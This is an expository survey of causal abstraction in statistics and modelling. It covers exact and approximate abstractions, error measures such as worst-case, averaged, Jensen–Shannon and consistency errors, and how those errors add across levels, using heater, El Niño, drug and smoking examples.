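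Their opening example is a model that fails to do so. Medical researchers once tested how total cholesterol affects heart disease by putting patients on diets that changed it. Some studies found that higher total cholesterol increased the disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. In a model that contains only the total, adding 20 units of LDL is the same intervention as adding 20 units of HDL. Their effects are opposite, so no law based on the total can predict both correctly.

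### Exact transformations

When the context is random, each intervention i produces a probability distribution $P^i$ over the states of a model. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if some map ω between their interventions satisfies

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad\text{for every allowed low-level intervention } i,$$

where τ(P) is the distribution of τ(x) when x has distribution P. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that someone could actually carry it out.

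The map ω must also preserve order, which means that adding to an intervention at the low level can't contradict it at the high level. Suppose X₁ equals 1 and a high-level variable records the sum X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second action adds to the first at the low level, but "set the sum to 0" contradicts "set the sum to 1" at the high level, so this translation is not allowed.

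Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications can be exact: dropping variables on which nobody intervenes, averaging groups of variables in certain linear models, and replacing a process with the equilibrium it settles into. They also prove that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation. They end by suggesting a looser definition that requires the distributions to be only approximately equal, because a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one.

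### Letting τ determine the interventions

The first problem found in the exact definition was that it was too loose. Beckers and Halpern show this with essentially these two models. In the first, a switch controls a lamp, and the only allowed interventions set the switch. In the second, the switch and the lamp are unconnected, and the only allowed interventions set both to "on" or both to "off". Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω translate "set the switch to on" into "set both to on". Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp only in the first.

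Choosing ω freely causes the trouble, so Beckers and Halpern compute it from τ. To translate a low-level intervention, they apply τ to every low-level state in which the intervened variables have the values the intervention sets. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which some variables Y have some values y, the translation is Y ← y. Otherwise, the intervention has no translation and the modeler can't allow it.

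This rule excludes setting one heater alone in the caretaker's building. If each setting runs from 0 to 10, fixing heater 1 at 4 limits the average to between 2 and 7, and no intervention on A produces that range. For the switch and the lamp, "set the switch" now translates into "set the switch", and the two models no longer match.

Some interventions have a translation that misrepresents their effect. For example, a detailed model might describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and a coarser model by only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so the rule translates this intervention into doing nothing. But changing the mass changes both energies. The coarser model is a sensible abstraction only if the modeler excludes interventions on the mass alone.

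The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level model if τ is surjective, ω is computed in this way, and the square commutes for every context and allowed intervention. The abstraction is constructive if τ sorts the low-level variables into separate clusters and computes each high-level variable from one cluster. An extra cluster may hold variables that the high-level model leaves out. For example, averaging two heaters into A and two rooms into B is constructive.

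### Wind, sea temperature and El Niño

Beckers and colleagues took their main example of inexact abstraction from *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016). The data were 13,140 pairs of maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each pair had one map of east–west wind and one of sea surface temperature, both with 495 grid cells. An algorithm sorted the wind maps and the temperature maps into four states each, without data on when El Niño had occurred.

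In principle, two wind maps belong in the same state only if they give every temperature map exactly the same probability. Chalupka and colleagues note that almost no pair of distributions would satisfy such a strict condition, so scientists who use coarse variables must be assuming that it holds approximately. Their algorithm predicts an average temperature map from each wind map and groups the wind maps whose predictions are similar. It then estimates how often each temperature state accompanies each wind state:

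| Wind state | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

About three quarters of the weeks in the "El Niño" state had sea temperatures more than 0.5 °C above normal in the region that climate scientists use to define El Niño. This figure comes from observations, not experiments, and the sea also affects the wind. Beckers and colleagues ignore this feedback and treat the wind map W as a cause of the temperature map T. The high-level model has a wind variable C and a temperature variable E.

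### The worst-case error

To measure the mismatch, the modeler first chooses a metric $d_H$ on high-level states. The error of Beckers and colleagues is then

$$d_\tau(M_L,M_H)=\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i,\,u}\; d_H\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

Here i ranges over the allowed low-level interventions, u over the low-level contexts, and τ_U over the surjective maps from low-level to high-level contexts. If the error is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α-approximate abstraction.

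The inner term is the gap between the two routes around the square. In the climate example, for one wind map and one context, it is the distance between the state of the detailed model's temperature map and the state the coarse model predicts. The maximum picks the wind map and context with the largest distance, and the minimum picks the way of matching contexts that makes this largest distance as small as possible.

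In the building where heater 1 warms its own room by 2.2 degrees per unit, the true average rise is 1.6X₁ + 1.5X₂. Let the distance between two high-level states be the difference in A plus the difference in B. The law B = 3A is wrong by 0.1X₁, so its error is 1 degree, reached when heater 1 is at 10. The law B = 3.1A is wrong by 0.05 times the difference between the settings, so its error is 0.5 degrees. No other law based on A can do better, because when A = 5 the true rise can be anything from 15 to 16 degrees.

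The matching of contexts can matter, although Beckers and colleagues minimize over τ_U because they consider it unimportant. Suppose one model has a lamp that is on in context 1 and off in context 0, another has the reverse, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Compared context by context, the models always disagree. Yet the error d_τ is 0, because τ_U can match context 0 with context 1. For models with the same variables, the direct comparison can give a larger error than d_τ, so the paper's Proposition 3.4, which equates the two, holds in only one direction. To use the coarse model in a real situation, a modeler must therefore also know which high-level context corresponds to that situation.

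Earlier methods compared causal models by their graphs, which have an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ. The structural intervention distance, proposed by Peters and Bühlmann in 2015, counts the pairs (X, Y) for which setting X leads to different distributions of Y in the two models. If heater 1 has an effect of 2 in one model and 2.2 in the other, the Hamming distance is 0. The intervention distance is positive, but it would be the same if the 2.2 were 20. Neither distance applies to models with different variables.

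### Average errors and large errors

If the contexts have probabilities, the modeler can average over them. Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over contexts with an expectation:

$$d_\tau(M_L,M_H)=\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i}\;\sum_{u}\Pr\nolimits_L(u)\; d_H\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

The minimum now covers only matchings that turn the low-level probabilities of contexts into the high-level ones. The intervention is still the worst one.

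Suppose the frequencies in the climate table also described what happens when someone sets the wind, and that any two different temperature states are at distance 1. A coarse model that always predicts the most frequent temperature state would be wrong in a quarter of contexts after westerly wind along the equator, and in about a third after easterly wind along or north of it. Its average error would be about one third.

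A second version is for modelers who don't mind small errors but want to avoid serious ones. It is the probability that the distance is at least a threshold β, again for the worst intervention. In the example below, there is a single intervention and gaps are measured in degrees.

| Gap between the two routes | Worst case | Average | Probability of a gap of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in 99% of contexts, 5 in the rest | 5 | 0.149 | 0.01 |
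| 0.15 in every context | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The two models have nearly the same average error, but only the first can be badly wrong. The average still limits how often this happens, because by Markov's inequality, an average error of α means that a gap of β or more has probability at most α/β. For example, if the average error is 0.15 degrees, the gap can be 1 degree or more in at most 15 percent of contexts.

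If the average error is zero, both routes always give the same probability distribution, but the converse, which Beckers and colleagues also claim, is false. For example, suppose two models of a drug each have two equally common types of patient. In the first model, one type always recovers and the other never does. In the second, one type recovers only with the drug and the other only without it. Both models predict that half of all patients recover, with or without the drug, so no randomized trial could tell them apart. Yet any matching of patient types that makes all the outcomes agree without the drug makes them all disagree with the drug, and the error is 1. The matching works like a coupling, except that the same matching must be used for every intervention. The measure therefore also compares what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

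### Averaging over the ways to intervene

Usually many low-level interventions implement the same high-level one. Someone could set the average temperature of a room to 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a worst-case error has to cover this case. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often know something about how an intervention is carried out. For example, if the heater has a fan, the air will probably be warm throughout the room.

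They express such knowledge as an intervention distribution. It gives the probability $\Pr_I(i \mid j)$ that someone who carries out the high-level intervention j does so through the low-level intervention i. All allowed implementations of j must have positive probability, and all other interventions have probability zero. The error becomes

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{j}\;\sum_{u}\Pr\nolimits_L(u)\sum_{i}\Pr\nolimits_I(i\mid j)\; d_H\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),j\big)\Big).$$

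The worst case is now only over the high-level intervention j. In the climate example, j might be "make the wind westerly along the equator", and the inner sum averages over all the wind maps in that state.

Suppose the caretaker controls both heaters with one dial. The dial gives them the same setting nine times out of ten and otherwise sets heater 1 two units higher. The law B = 3.1A is exact when the settings match and wrong by 0.1 degrees when they differ, so its average error is 0.01 degrees, compared with 0.5 when every combination of settings counts. The error is this small only because of how this dial sets the heaters. With a dial that mostly uses heater 1, the same law would be much less accurate in the same building.

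Rischel and Weichwald adopted this idea, although they criticize other parts of the approach. Rubenstein and colleagues could only allow or exclude an intervention, whereas a distribution can also assign higher probability to some implementations than to others. The idea also applies to the cholesterol problem. An abstraction that replaces LDL and HDL with their sum has a low error if doctors use only diets with similar effects on the two kinds, and a higher error if they may use any diet.

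### Combining an exact step with an approximate one

Scientists often simplify in two steps, one exact and one approximate. Suppose first that $M_H$ is an exact abstraction of $M_L$, and that $M_H'$ has the same variables as $M_H$ and predictions within α of those of $M_H$. Beckers and colleagues prove that the error of $M_H'$ relative to $M_L$ is at most α. The translated low-level result equals the prediction of $M_H$, so the only error is the gap between $M_H$ and $M_H'$. In the original building, where B = 3A is exact, a caretaker who uses B = 3.1A instead is wrong by at most 1 degree.

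The approximation can also come first. The ideal gas law is an example: a physicist first pretends that molecules collide without friction, and then replaces their average kinetic energy with a temperature. Let $M_L'$ be the detailed model, let $M_L$ approximate it within α, and let $M_H$ be an exact abstraction of $M_L$. The error of $M_H$ relative to $M_L'$ is then at most kα, where

$$k=\max_{i,\,u}\;\frac{d_H\big(\tau(M_L'(u,i)),\,\tau(M_L(u,i))\big)}{d_L\big(M_L'(u,i),\,M_L(u,i)\big)}.$$

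The factor k is needed because α is a distance between low-level states, while the final error is a distance between high-level states. The maximum covers only pairs of states that the two models produce, so k is at most the Lipschitz constant of τ.

Suppose an engineer treats the stronger heater as if it had the original strength of 2, then uses the exact law B = 3A. This changes the rise in room 1 by up to 2 degrees. If the low-level distance is the sum of the differences in all variables, then α = 2. Averaging the two rooms halves the difference, so k = 1/2 and the bound is 1 degree, which is the true error of the law.

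A map with a threshold can make k very large. Suppose τ outputs "El Niño" when the sea is more than 0.5 °C warmer than normal and "no El Niño" otherwise, and the two outputs are at distance 1. A simulation that is 0.02 °C too warm everywhere can turn an anomaly of 0.49 °C into 0.51 °C, which changes the output. Then k is at least 50, and the bound kα is at least 1, which is too large to rule out complete disagreement between the models. Computing k exactly also requires running both low-level models, which would give the high-level error directly. The bound therefore saves work mainly when the modeler already knows how much τ can stretch distances.

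### Why some approximate abstractions cannot be split

Beckers and colleagues give a small example of an approximate abstraction that is not the result of one exact and one approximate step. Three variables with values 0 and 1 form a chain in which X₁ copies the context, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. The abstraction map combines X₁ and X₃ into one high-level variable, Y₁ = (X₁, X₃), and keeps X₂ as Y₂. The allowed interventions are setting X₁ and X₃ together, setting X₂ alone, setting all three, and doing nothing.

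Setting X₁ and X₃ makes X₂ take the value of X₁, so an exact high-level model would need Y₂ to depend on Y₁. Setting X₂ makes X₃ take the value of X₂, so Y₁ would also have to depend on Y₂. These dependencies form a loop, which models in this framework can't contain. So no exact abstraction with these high-level variables exists, and a later approximation would have nothing to apply to.

An approximate abstraction does exist. In the paper's high-level model, Y₁ is two copies of the context and Y₂ copies the first part of Y₁. The model is wrong only in omitting the effect of X₂ on X₃. If the distance counts the binary digits that differ, the error is 1.

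The step does split in the other order, into an approximation followed by an exact abstraction. If we change the detailed model so that X₃ copies the context instead of X₂, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the changed model. Beckers and colleagues prove that such a changed model always exists if τ is constructive, and that an algorithm can build it in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of contexts.

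Without a constructive map, this order can also fail. In another of the paper's examples, two high-level variables record whether A equals B and whether B equals C, so B contributes to both. The high-level model predicts equality under every intervention. An exact low-level counterpart would need A to follow B when B is set, and B to follow A when A is set, which is again a loop. In general, a program can quickly check a proposed split, but the paper gives no fast way to find one.

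The theorem for constructive maps also doesn't limit how far the changed low-level model can be from the original. For each high-level prediction, the proof uses any low-level state that τ maps to it. If the predicted average rise is 9 degrees, that state could have rises of 0 and 18 degrees in two rooms that actually warm by 10 and 8. The changed model would then describe the building badly even though it fits the caretaker's law perfectly, so calling it an approximation of the original may be misleading.

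### What the error guarantees

If the worst-case error is α, the high-level prediction is within α of the translated low-level result for every allowed intervention and every context under the best matching. The average versions guarantee this only on average. Neither kind of error limits mistakes in details that τ discards. For example, a caretaker may predict the average temperature rise perfectly while one room is freezing and another is overheated.

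The guarantee also does not cover interventions that the modeler has not allowed. This matters most for variables that the high-level model omits. If an intervention on an omitted variable is allowed, it translates into doing nothing in the high-level model, and any effect it has on the high-level variables counts as an error. If such interventions are not allowed, the error can be zero even when an omitted variable has a large influence. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested over thirty measures on ten systems with known correct explanations. Only causal measures reliably separated valid from invalid explanations, and only if they also included interventions on the omitted variables.

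An average error also depends on how often each context occurs. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, therefore look for abstractions that keep the error small under every distribution of contexts near the observed one. This protects against moderate changes in the environment.

### Choosing the metric

All of these guarantees depend on the metric $d_H$, which Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave to the user because researchers who look at the same data may care about different things. In their example, a model has five variables, including gender and height, and the distance is a weighted combination of the differences in these variables. A researcher who doesn't care about wrong predictions of gender can give it weight 0, and another can do the same with height. (With a weight of 0, the distance is only a pseudometric, since states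 that differ only in gender are at distance 0.) The same coarse model may then be excellent for one researcher and useless for the other.

Rischel and Weichwald accept that this flexibility is an advantage but raise two objections. First, a modeler can choose a metric on high-level variables only after choosing the variables and deciding how important each one is, but the error was supposed to help compare candidate abstractions. Second, a modeler who knows enough about the intended use to choose a metric could test the coarse model on that task directly. If the use is unknown, they argue, the error should measure the coarse model's general resemblance to the detailed model. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which needs no metric on outcomes. It therefore treats two definite predictions that differ by 0.1 degrees as being as far apart as two that differ by 10 degrees.

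The second objection seems too strong for variables with familiar units. A caretaker may know that half a degree hardly matters without being able to list every decision the model will support. The first objection is more serious when an algorithm has constructed the variables. For the four sea temperature states, it isn't obvious whether mistaking El Niño for "Warm" should count as large an error as mistaking it for La Niña, and the model's error depends on the answer.

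Most later work, including that of Méloux and colleagues and Felekis and colleagues, still lets the user choose the measure of discrepancy. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) combines a chosen distance on high-level states with a probability distribution over low-level interventions. It proves that, under regularity conditions, a bound on the error of a learned abstraction falls linearly with the loss that the learning algorithm minimizes.

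## When causal abstraction errors add up, 2020 to 2026

A modeler who simplifies a causal model several times usually checks each new version only against the previous one. Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two such checks both look reassuring, yet the last model is far from the first. They measure each step with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how poorly a distribution q describes samples from a distribution p:

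$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

### Two small steps and one large error

Two air conditioners affect the temperature T of a room. The temperature and the air conditioners' settings each range from 1 to 100, and the settings are random and independent unless someone fixes them. In the original model M, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n² if both air conditioners are set to 100, to 1/n³ if only the first is, and to 1/100ⁿ otherwise.

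The first simplification, M′, drops the influence of the second air conditioner. For each setting of the first, it predicts the average over all settings of the second. The next model, M″, drops the influence of the first air conditioner too, so it always predicts the same distribution. If someone now sets both air conditioners to 100, the three models give these probabilities:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 2 or 3 | T ≥ 4 |
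|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.612 | 0.221 | 0.168 |
| M′ | 0.830 | 0.136 | 0.035 |
| M″ | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |

The divergence is 0.22 from M to M′ and 0.39 from M′ to M″, but 1.52 from M to M″, more than twice the sum. (The paper says that M″ gives temperatures above 1 a probability of 0.01 percent, but its formulas give about 1.2 percent.)

The excess arises because the divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. Temperatures of 4 or more are about 100 times less likely under M″ than under M′. Their probability under M′ is only 3.5 percent, so they add 0.16 to the divergence of the second step. Under M their probability is almost 17 percent, and they add 1.06 to the divergence between M and M″. Rischel and Weichwald show that the excess has no upper limit by constructing cases where the overall divergence is arbitrarily large even though both steps have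 arbitrarily small divergences.

The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)}.$$

The ratio p(x)/m(x) is at most 2, so an outcome that is nearly impossible under one distribution can't produce a huge term. Rischel and Weichwald's figures use natural logarithms. We use base 2 from here on, so the distance runs from 0 to 1.

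| Measure | M to M′ | M′ to M″ | Sum | M to M″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, natural logarithms | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

### Proof of the additive bound

In Rischel and Weichwald's framework, each simplification comes with two maps. An intervention kernel a chooses how to carry out a high-level intervention in the detailed model, possibly at random, like the intervention distributions of 2019. A measurement map m computes the high-level variables from the low-level ones. (A kernel is a function with a random output: it assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs.)

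Let I be the kernel that takes an intervention on M to the resulting distribution over M's variables, and let I′ do the same for M′. The error of the step from M to M′ is

$$e = d\big(I',\; m\circ I\circ a\big).$$

In the second argument, read from right to left, we pick a low-level intervention, run M and measure the high-level variables. The distance between two kernels is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between their outputs on any single input, so e is the error for the worst high-level intervention.

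The proof needs the triangle inequality and the fact that composing two kernels with a third never increases their distance. The second fact follows from what the squared distance measures. If a fair coin decides whether a sample comes from p or q, the squared distance is the information, in bits, that the sample gives about the coin.

- Processing the sample afterwards cannot add information about the coin, so d(h∘f, h∘g) ≤ d(f, g).
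- If f and g receive a random input, the sample is at most as informative as it would be if we also knew the input. Even then it would tell us no more than with the most revealing input, so d(f∘h, g∘h) ≤ d(f, g).

Now suppose a second step leads from M′ to M″, with intervention kernel b, measurement map n and error e′ = d(I″, n∘I′∘b). The combined step applies b and then a to interventions, and m and then n to results. Its error satisfies

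$$d(I'',\,n\,m\,I\,a\,b)\;\le\; d(I'',\,n\,I'\,b)+d(n\,I'\,b,\;n\,m\,I\,a\,b)\;\le\; e'+d(I',\,m\,I\,a)\;=\;e'+e.$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second removes the shared maps n and b. The proof uses no other property of the Jensen–Shannon distance, so total variation errors add in the same way. The argument fails without the square root. For example, two steps that each have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.01, and therefore a distance of 0.1, can together produce a divergence of almost 0.04.

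Errors averaged over interventions need an extra condition to add up across levels. Méloux and colleagues find that such an average adds if the intervention distributions of the two steps are compatible. Suppose M′ is wrong by 5 degrees for one intervention in a hundred and exact for the rest, so that its average error is 0.05 degrees. If every intervention in M″ uses that one intervention, M″ can match M′ perfectly and still be wrong by 5 degrees. The average would have reflected this error only if the modeler had tested M′ with the interventions that M″ uses. The discrepancy must also obey the triangle inequality. Squared error does not, because two gaps of 1 degree can make a gap of 2 degrees, whose square is 4, while the squares of the two smaller gaps add up to only 2.

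Felekis and colleagues average over interventions too. In their framework, zero error guarantees a match on all interventions except a set with probability zero.

### Distances between outcomes

Rischel and Weichwald note that the Jensen–Shannon distance could be replaced with the Kantorovich distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Post-processing can then increase the distance between two models' predictions. In their counterexample, two outcomes are at distance 1, and an identity map sends them to a space where the same outcomes are at distance 2. If two models each predict a different one of these outcomes with certainty, the distance between their predictions is 1 before the map and 2 after it.

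They therefore restrict the framework to non-expansive maps, the condition that also makes errors add when engineers combine processes. In the proof above, only the second measurement map n has to be non-expansive. The intervention kernel b doesn't have to be, because it only sets the probabilities of the inputs, and averaging over inputs never raises the Kantorovich distance above the largest distance for any single input. If n stretches distances by up to a factor K, the bound becomes Ke + e′, as in the heater example's conversion to Fahrenheit.

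For a change of units, the modeler can fix this by rescaling the distance on the new variables. Rescaling cannot fix it for a threshold on a continuous variable, such as the temperature threshold for El Niño, because two temperatures on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close together.

Every map is non-expansive under the Jensen–Shannon distance, so additivity holds. But any two different definite predictions are at the maximum distance of 1, so for deterministic models such as the caretaker's, additivity is informative only when every step is exact.

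### From an error to probabilities

For models with random outcomes, the Jensen–Shannon error limits how much the probability of any event can change. The derivation uses Pinsker's inequality, which states that TV(p, m)² ≤ ½D(p‖m), where TV is the total variation distance and D uses natural logarithms. Since m lies halfway between p and q, its total variation distance from each is TV(p, q)/2. The average of the two divergences is therefore at least TV(p, q)²/2. This average equals d² ln 2 when d uses base 2, so

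$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;d(p,q)\approx 1.18\,d(p,q).$$

If a model reaches its final form in five steps with errors of 0.05 each, no event's probability differs by more than about 0.30 between the first and last models under any high-level intervention. For the air conditioners, multiplying the distance of 0.45 by 1.18 gives a bound of 0.53, and the true difference is 0.38. The factor 1.18 can't be improved much for small differences. Coins that land heads with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55 are at distance 0.085, which gives a bound of 0.1001, and the true difference is 0.10.

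The bound is weaker for a chain of models that each add a rare outcome. If a failure has probability 0 in one model and 0.01 in another, the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is 0.071. Ten such steps add up to 0.71, which allows a probability to change by up to 0.83. The total variation errors for the same steps are 0.01 each and add up to 0.1. Total variation is therefore the better measure for someone who only needs to bound probabilities.

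Each distance compares distributions one intervention at a time, so the error between the two drug models that no randomized trial could tell apart is 0.

Rischel and Weichwald also use additivity to connect models with reality. In their game, one player picks an intervention and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the world or simulate it in the model. A second player sees the outcome and states the probability that it came from the world. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the second player's best average score is the squared Jensen–Shannon distance between world and model. If experiments show that M is within 0.1 of reality, and M′ is within 0.05 of M, no new experiments are needed to show that M′ is within 0.15 of reality. This requires carrying out interventions in M′ through those of M and computing the variables of M′ from measurements of M's variables.

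### Four routes around the square

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that a comparison can start at either level and end at either level. Let μ be the low-level kernel from a cause X to an effect Y, and ν its high-level counterpart. The map α turns low-level values into high-level ones, and α⁺ maps each high-level value back to one of its matching low-level values, each with equal probability.

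Suppose heater A has the settings off, medium and full, which make a room cold, warm and hot. A coarse model has only the settings "off" and "on", for which it predicts "cold" and "heated". Heater B is defective and leaves the room cold at medium but makes it hot at full. The coarse model of heater B predicts that "on" heats the room with probability 1/2.

| Measure | What it compares | Heater A | Heater B |
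|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | α∘μ with ν∘α | 0 | 0.56 |
| Interventional information loss | μ with α⁺∘ν∘α | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | ν with α∘μ∘α⁺ | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | μ∘α⁺ with α⁺∘ν | 0 | 0.39 |

The coarse model of heater A is always right, but it does not distinguish warm rooms from hot ones. Only information loss, whose comparison starts and ends at the low level, detects this. The coarse model of heater B is wrong about both the medium and full settings, but superresolution information loss is still zero because α⁺ mixes the two settings equally and the errors cancel.

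Zennaro and colleagues prove that information loss is always the largest of the four measures and superresolution information loss is always the smallest. They also warn that the uniform choice in α⁺ may have no physical meaning. Rischel and Weichwald's error takes the same route as superresolution information loss, but with an explicit intervention kernel in place of α⁺, so mistakes can also cancel. Méloux and colleagues prevent this cancellation in their top-down error by measuring the gap for each low-level intervention before averaging, which would give 0.56 for heater B.

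Méloux and colleagues also have a bottom-up version, which samples low-level interventions first. Both versions give zero error for the same models but can otherwise differ. On a gene regulatory network with a reversed causal rule, the top-down version gave the higher error because it intervened directly on the abstract states that exposed the mistake. When they added noise to the network, the bottom-up version gave higher errors to valid abstractions because its samples more often fell close to the boundaries between abstract states.

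Interventional consistency is the oldest of the four measures and dates to Rischel's work in 2020. Its overall error is the largest value over all pairs of disjoint sets of high-level variables. With only two such variables, there may be just one pair to check, as in an example in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022), where the error is about 0.077.

This overall error tends to be lower for models that predict very little. In an example by Zennaro and colleagues, a laboratory with a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer considers a simpler model with a consistency error of 0.385. An even simpler model has a single variable with one possible value. Both routes around the square end in that value with probability 1, so the model's error is 0 even though it carries no information. Superresolution information loss is never larger than consistency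 error, so it is also 0. Information loss usually reveals the problem because it compares the real low-level distribution with a uniform guess.

Consistency adds across levels by the argument given earlier. Zennaro and colleagues state the same for their other three measures, but their proof assumes that going back through two abstractions in turn gives the same result as going back through their composition. This can fail if the merged groups have different sizes. Suppose a machine has three modes and only mode 1 sets off an alarm. M′ merges modes 2 and 3, and M″ merges all three and predicts an alarm with probability 1/2. Both steps have a superresolution information loss of 0. Compared directly with the original, M″ has an error of 0.14, because a uniform choice among three modes sets off the alarm with probability 1/3. Méloux and colleagues also mention that composing valid abstractions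 in this framework doesn't always produce a valid one. Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernels avoid the problem because the combined kernel is defined as one kernel followed by the other.

### Errors along a causal path

Zennaro and colleagues prove that checking a large model arrow by arrow does not work in general, because the error from X to Z can be nonzero even when the errors from X to Y and from Y to Z are both zero.

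For example, in one low-level model, X is a fair coin, Y is always 0, and Z copies X. The high-level model has the same X and Y, but its Z is an independent fair coin. All abstraction maps leave values unchanged, so the four measures coincide.

- If we set X, both models give Y = 0, so the error is 0.
- If we set Y, Z is a fair coin in both models, so the error is again 0.
- If we set X to 1, Z is 1 in the low-level model and a fair coin in the high-level one. The error is 0.56.

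With a 100-sided die instead of a coin, the total variation distance in the last case would be 0.99, so the third error can be close to its maximum of 1 even when the other two are zero.

In a plain chain X → Y → Z, where X affects Z only through Y and no common cause links the variables, consistency errors do add. Let f and g be the low-level kernels from X to Y and from Y to Z, let f′ and g′ be the high-level ones, and let α, β and γ be the abstraction maps for X, Y and Z. The effect of X on Z is then g∘f in one model and g′∘f′ in the other, and

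$$d(\gamma g f,\; g' f'\alpha)\le d(\gamma g f,\; g'\beta f)+d(g'\beta f,\; g' f'\alpha)\le d(\gamma g,\; g'\beta)+d(\beta f,\; f'\alpha).$$

The last two terms are the errors from Y to Z and from X to Y. The argument depends on Z responding the same way to a value of Y whether someone set Y or X produced it.

A direct arrow from X to Z breaks this assumption, as in the example with the copied coin. A common cause of Y and Z can break it too. Suppose U is a hidden fair coin, Y differs from X exactly when U = 1, and Z differs from Y exactly when U = 1. If we set X, Y is a fair coin, and if we set Y, Z is a fair coin. But if we set only X, Z always equals X, because the two differences cancel. A high-level model in which Y and Z are independent fair coins therefore has no error from X to Y or from Y to Z, but an error of 0.56 from X to Z.

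With a direct arrow, the modeler can reveal the mismatch by setting X and Y together and comparing Z. With the hidden coin, that comparison gives an error of 0 because setting Y removes one of the two flips, so she has to set X alone and compare Z.

Superresolution information loss can fail to add up even in a plain chain. Suppose a thermostat always sets heater B to full when it switches the heater on, but the coarse model contains only "on" and doesn't distinguish medium from full. The measured error is zero both from the thermostat to the heater and from the heater to the room. Yet the thermostat always heats the room, while the coarse model gives this a probability of 1/2, because the measure assumes that medium and full are equally common and this thermostat never uses medium.

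Joint interventions cause a similar problem. Let W₁ and W₂ be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 in the low-level model if they differ and 0 if they match. In the high-level model, Y is an independent fair coin. Setting W₁ or W₂ alone leaves Y random in both models, but setting both determines Y only in the low-level model. Zennaro and colleagues prove that none of their measures lets a modeler infer the error of the joint intervention from the errors of the separate ones.

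### Choosing which effects to check

Because of these failures, a complete evaluation has to cover every pair of disjoint sets of high-level variables. Ten variables give 57,002 such pairs, so Zennaro and colleagues suggest smaller selections, such as comparing each variable only with its direct causes in the high-level graph. This requires about one comparison per variable, but it can miss arrows that the high-level model leaves out. If the high-level graph for the copied coin is X → Y → Z, the selection contains only X → Y and Y → Z, and the overall error is zero.

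A smaller selection of causal pairs can still work better for a known task. In one simulation, Zennaro and colleagues searched for an abstraction that predicts lung cancer after a change in a person's environment. When they used all causal pairs, the resulting abstraction's low-level predictions differed from the high-level model's by 0.22 to 0.28, depending on the environment. Using only direct causes reduced the differences to between 0.12 and 0.18. The larger selection had led to a compromise among many interventions, most of them irrelevant to this prediction.

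### The smoking simulation

Another simulation shows how much the choice of measure matters. One laboratory has a detailed model of smoking, several health variables and car accidents. A second has a simple model in which smoking affects a coarse health index, but it hasn't chosen the details. Zennaro and colleagues chose among three candidate mechanisms for the simple model, along with the abstraction maps, by minimizing either consistency error or information loss.

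They then replaced part of the detailed model with the simple one. The replacement translates smoking to the high level, predicts the health index, and spreads each index value evenly over the matching low-level values. The rest of the detailed model uses the result to predict car accidents.

| Probability of a car accident | Smoking set to 0 | Smoking set to 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.679 | 0.766 | 0.087 |
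| With the part tuned for consistency | 0.256 | 0.341 | 0.085 |
| With the part tuned for information loss | 0.427 | 0.680 | 0.253 |

Minimizing information loss gave the better estimates of both probabilities, as Zennaro and colleagues intended, although the estimate for non-smokers was still 0.25 too low. Tuning for consistency was far better for the health index itself. The two models then differed by at most 0.007, compared with 0.085 and 0.118 when the laboratory minimized information loss.

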